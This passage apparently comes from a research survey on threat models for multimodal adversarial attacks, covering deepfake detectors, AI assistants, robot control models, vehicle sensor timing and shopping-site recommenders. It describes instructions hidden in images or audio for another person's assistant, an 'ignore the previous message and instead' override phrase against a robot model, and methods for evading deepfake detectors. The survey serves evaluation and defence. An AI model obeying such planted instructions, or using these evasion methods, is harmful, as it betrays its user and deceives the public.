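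None of those distortions was an optimised attack. Searches found no full study that compares how an audio-visual deepfake detector performs when the sound, the picture or both are attacked. *Evaluating the Vulnerability of Deepfake Detectors to Multimodal Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a student project with advisers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, set out to make that comparison, but its abstract gives no results. The closest measurements are from Chen and colleagues' attacks on the speaker-detection model, in which altering both sound and video did clearly more damage than altering the video alone.

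An attack designed for ordinary audio-visual classifiers could make a fake easier to detect. The attack by Zhang and colleagues makes the sound and picture features less similar, and many fake detectors check for that mismatch. An evaluator would need to reverse that part of the attack so that it rewards similarity between the two.

An uploader usually doesn't know which detector a platform runs, so attacks have to transfer from other models. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested transfer among 60 detectors. Averaged over the models used to compute the attacks, one method succeeded 7.21% of the time and another 19.52%. An oracle with access to several source models and both methods succeeded 64.48% of the time, even when no source matched the target's architecture or training data. An uploader who can try several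 versions and see which stay online is closer to the oracle than to the averages, although each rejected upload may put the account at risk.

### When a small change is the wrong limit

*Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams altered deepfakes supplied by the organisers. The organisers scored each team on how often it fooled the detectors and on structural similarity, a measure of how closely the altered image matches the one supplied. This gives every team the same task, but a real faker has no reason to stay close to the unaltered fake, because the audience never sees it and a different fake of the same person would work just as well.

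Attackers can also generate new material until some of it evades detection. *FoeGlass* (2026) attacks detectors of faked speech by producing new recordings with text-to-speech software. Recordings made to fool one detector also tended to fool others, and in almost all cases they did so more often than recordings generated without guidance. Detectors trained on speech from one of the generators were better at resisting that generator's output. A noise budget would exclude this attack, because there is no original recording to measure changes from.

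*Consistency-aware Fake Videos Detection on Short Video Platforms* (2025) describes how makers of fake news videos save money by adding new text or narration to real news footage. They may not need generated media, because the story can be false even when every frame is genuine.

A better limit is whether the content still serves the attacker's purpose. Let U measure this, for instance as the share of viewers who believe the person in the video said the words. If u is the lowest value the attacker would accept, the feasible set is

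S_use = { (x_1, …, x_k) : U(x_1, …, x_k) ≥ u, and every stream outside A is unchanged }

An evaluator can apply this in four steps:

1. Define the purpose before running the attack, such as conveying a given insult or selling a given product.
2. Let the attacker edit or replace anything in A, and cap the number of attempts, the time and the money.
3. Show the results to people who haven't seen an original, and ask what message they take from them.
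4. Count an attack as successful only if it gets past the model and still serves its purpose.

If 60% of a faker's videos get past a detector and viewers believe half of those, the useful success rate is 30%.

Evtimov and colleagues required altered memes to keep their original meaning for human readers, but they enforced this with numerical limits and report no test with readers. The image limit was 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 25 of 255 brightness steps, or three times the common budget of 8. They also scrambled the text until nobody could read it, and included the result only as an upper bound, since those memes would count as failures under a purpose limit.

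Replacing a small-change budget with a purpose limit allows some new attacks and rules out others. The attacker can now rewrite a message completely if it still serves its purpose, but can no longer make even a small edit that defeats that purpose. A robustness score under one limit therefore implies little about robustness under the other.

Small-change budgets still make sense when somebody could notice the change, such as a user whose photograph an attacker has altered in transit. A budget shared among streams makes sense if the attacker must divide a limited resource between them, such as a fixed number of hours for editing both sound and picture.

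### Planting content for another person's assistant

An AI assistant may read a web page, image or video that a stranger prepared, while its user writes the request. Kapoor and colleagues describe attacks of this kind, in which the attacker hides an instruction in an image or recording and the accompanying text prompt is harmless. The attacker can't edit the request and may have to guess what it will be, so one perturbation has to work for many requests:

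maximise, over δ in S_A, the average over likely requests T of L(f(x + δ, T), y_T)

Here y_T is the right answer to request T. If an evaluator optimises the attack for one request and tests it on the same request, the result can overstate what an attacker who doesn't know the request in advance could do. Testing on requests not used in the optimisation avoids this.

*SoundBreak* (2026) tests an attacker who alters only the sound given to three models that take audio, video and text. Its six attack objectives target different stages of the model, from the encoder's features to the final output, and it reports that changing the sound alone can degrade the models' reasoning. Someone who supplies only the soundtrack for another person's video has this kind of access. Someone who posts a whole video also controls the picture. In Chen and Ghadiyaram's tests on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, misleading speech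 was far more effective when matching text appeared on screen.

### Reaching a robot's instructions and camera

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked one such model, OpenVLA, in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. They ran each task five times and recorded how often the robot failed.

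| Attack | Stream | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised word changes | Text | 79.23% |
| Word changes that keep the sentence natural, four kinds | Text | 39.88–74.11% |
| Random code added at the end | Text | 82.26% |
| Misleading opening | Text | 40.54% |
| Patch that resembles an object in the scene | Image | 75.4% |
| Patch on the robot's arm | Image | 100% |
| Image noise, six kinds | Image | 48.46–84.87% |
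| Cross-modal attack | Text and image | 95.56–100% |

The cross-modal attack did more damage than almost every attack on a single input, but the arm patch alone made the robot fail every time. An attacker with access to both inputs couldn't do better than that, so the experiment can't show what access to the instruction adds.

Yan and colleagues don't report how often the robot fails without an attack, but they say it completes fewer tasks in the other three LIBERO categories than in the simplest one. Some failures in the table would have happened without the attack. They also report cross-modal results only for pairs of different task categories, which suggests the attack combines material from two kinds of task. If an instruction named an object missing from the scene, any robot would fail.

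The text results also depend on who writes the instruction. Someone who can write all of it doesn't need an adversarial attack, because they can order the robot to do something else. One of the attacks adds "ignore the previous message and instead …" to the instruction, and a robot that obeys counts as a failure. These tests are more informative about an attacker who can insert a few words into an owner's message. An attacker who can only place a patch in the scene controls just the image stream.

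### Getting inside a vehicle's network

An attacker who gets into a vehicle's software may be able to change sensor data directly, without a laser or a printed patch. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. This gives the attacker control of the entire camera stream but leaves data from the other sensors unaltered.

Another option is to leave the data alone and change its timing. Fusion software has to decide which camera frame belongs with which LiDAR scan, and typically accepts a pair if their timestamps, t_C and t_L, differ by no more than a tolerance τ:

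|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu, which works because the software never observes the true capture times, u_C and u_L. If an attacker puts a new timestamp on an old LiDAR scan, |t_C − t_L| stays within the tolerance while |u_C − u_L| grows.

The attacker could get in through the diagnostic port, the entertainment system, a software update or a component altered before sale. What they control next depends on what they reach:

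- A compromised sensor computer lets the attacker forge that sensor's timestamps.
- Control of the network clock affects every sensor that follows it. On a test network of four small computers, a malicious device claimed to have the best clock, and the others accepted it as the reference.
- On a network that doesn't check who sends each message, the attacker can impersonate a sensor and replay its old data.

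The team tested the effect of such delays on recorded driving data. These are the mean average precision scores for cars:

| One-frame delay | MVXNet, KITTI data | BEVFusion, nuScenes data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | Almost unchanged | About 82 |
| LiDAR | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | About the same as LiDAR alone | 9.6 |

One KITTI frame lasts about a tenth of a second. A car approaching at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres in that time, so boxes drawn from the old scan can miss it. If only annotated nuScenes frames are counted, a one-frame delay is half a second. Delaying both sensors lowered BEVFusion's score by about 79 points, more than the combined total of about 65 points from delaying each sensor separately.

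Delaying the camera by three frames reduced the tracking accuracy of MMF-JDT, a tracking model, by 73%. Delaying both the camera and the LiDAR by the same five frames reduced it by only 1.4%, because the two streams still matched each other and stayed in order. Random delays of up to five frames in both streams reduced it by 60.5%. An evaluator who tried only equal delays would conclude that access to both sensors barely matters, although an attacker with that access could delay only the camera and do much more damage. A high tracking score also doesn't prove that the car is safe, since a car that receives all its sensor data half a second late may brake too late.

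An ordinary perturbation budget doesn't describe a replay attack well. Every replayed scan is a genuine recording, but most of its points may differ greatly from those in the current scan. The relevant limits are the timestamp tolerance, the age of the data and how regularly messages arrive.

In a simulation of the Autoware driving system, Shahriar and colleagues impersonated three LiDARs. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They haven't tested the attack on a real vehicle, where irregular network delays could make the timing harder to control. The attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the sensors and network.

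They also trained a detector to flag when camera and LiDAR features stop matching. It ranked an attacked sample as more suspicious than a clean one about 97% to 99% of the time for constant delays and 88% to 92% of the time for random delays. They warn that the detector may fail against adaptive attacks.

### Selling on a shopping site

A seller controls a product's picture and description but can't edit buyers' purchase histories. To test this kind of access, an evaluator should let the attacker change both the image and text inputs but not the histories. The recommendation attacks in *Band Together* follow this pattern, but they alter embeddings, whereas a seller has to upload an actual picture and text.

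The purpose limit depends on the seller's aim. Someone promoting a legal product needs a listing that buyers still find attractive and accurate. A seller of counterfeit goods or drugs, an example Evtimov and colleagues mention, needs buyers to recognise the product while the site's classifier misses it. If sellers also create fake accounts to buy their own products, they can influence the histories too, and the evaluator has to add that stream to A.

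The table lists what each kind of digital access allows. "Purpose limit" means that the content must remain useful to the attacker, no matter how much it differs from any original.

| Access point | Streams controlled | Real constraint | Matching threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a captioned image | Image and text | Readers must still get the message | All-source, with a purpose limit |
| Uploading a fake video | Sound and picture | Viewers must believe it; limited number of uploads | All-source, with a purpose limit |
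| Planting a file for an assistant | Everything in the file, but not the user's request | Must work for requests the attacker can't see | All-source on the file's streams only |
| Inserting words into a robot's instruction | Text | The owner's command stays in place | One fixed stream, with a limit on added words |
| Intercepting one sensor's data | That sensor's content | Data must pass format and consistency checks | One fixed stream, with no small-change limit |
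| Controlling a vehicle's clock | Timing of every sensor that follows it | Content stays genuine; one clock drives all the changes | Linked timing changes, similar to a shared-object attack |
| Impersonating several sensors | Content and timing of those sensors | Timestamps must fit; genuine messages may still arrive | All-source on those sensors |
| Selling on a shopping site | Picture and description, but not buyers' histories | The listing must still sell the product | All-source on the item's streams, with a purpose limit |
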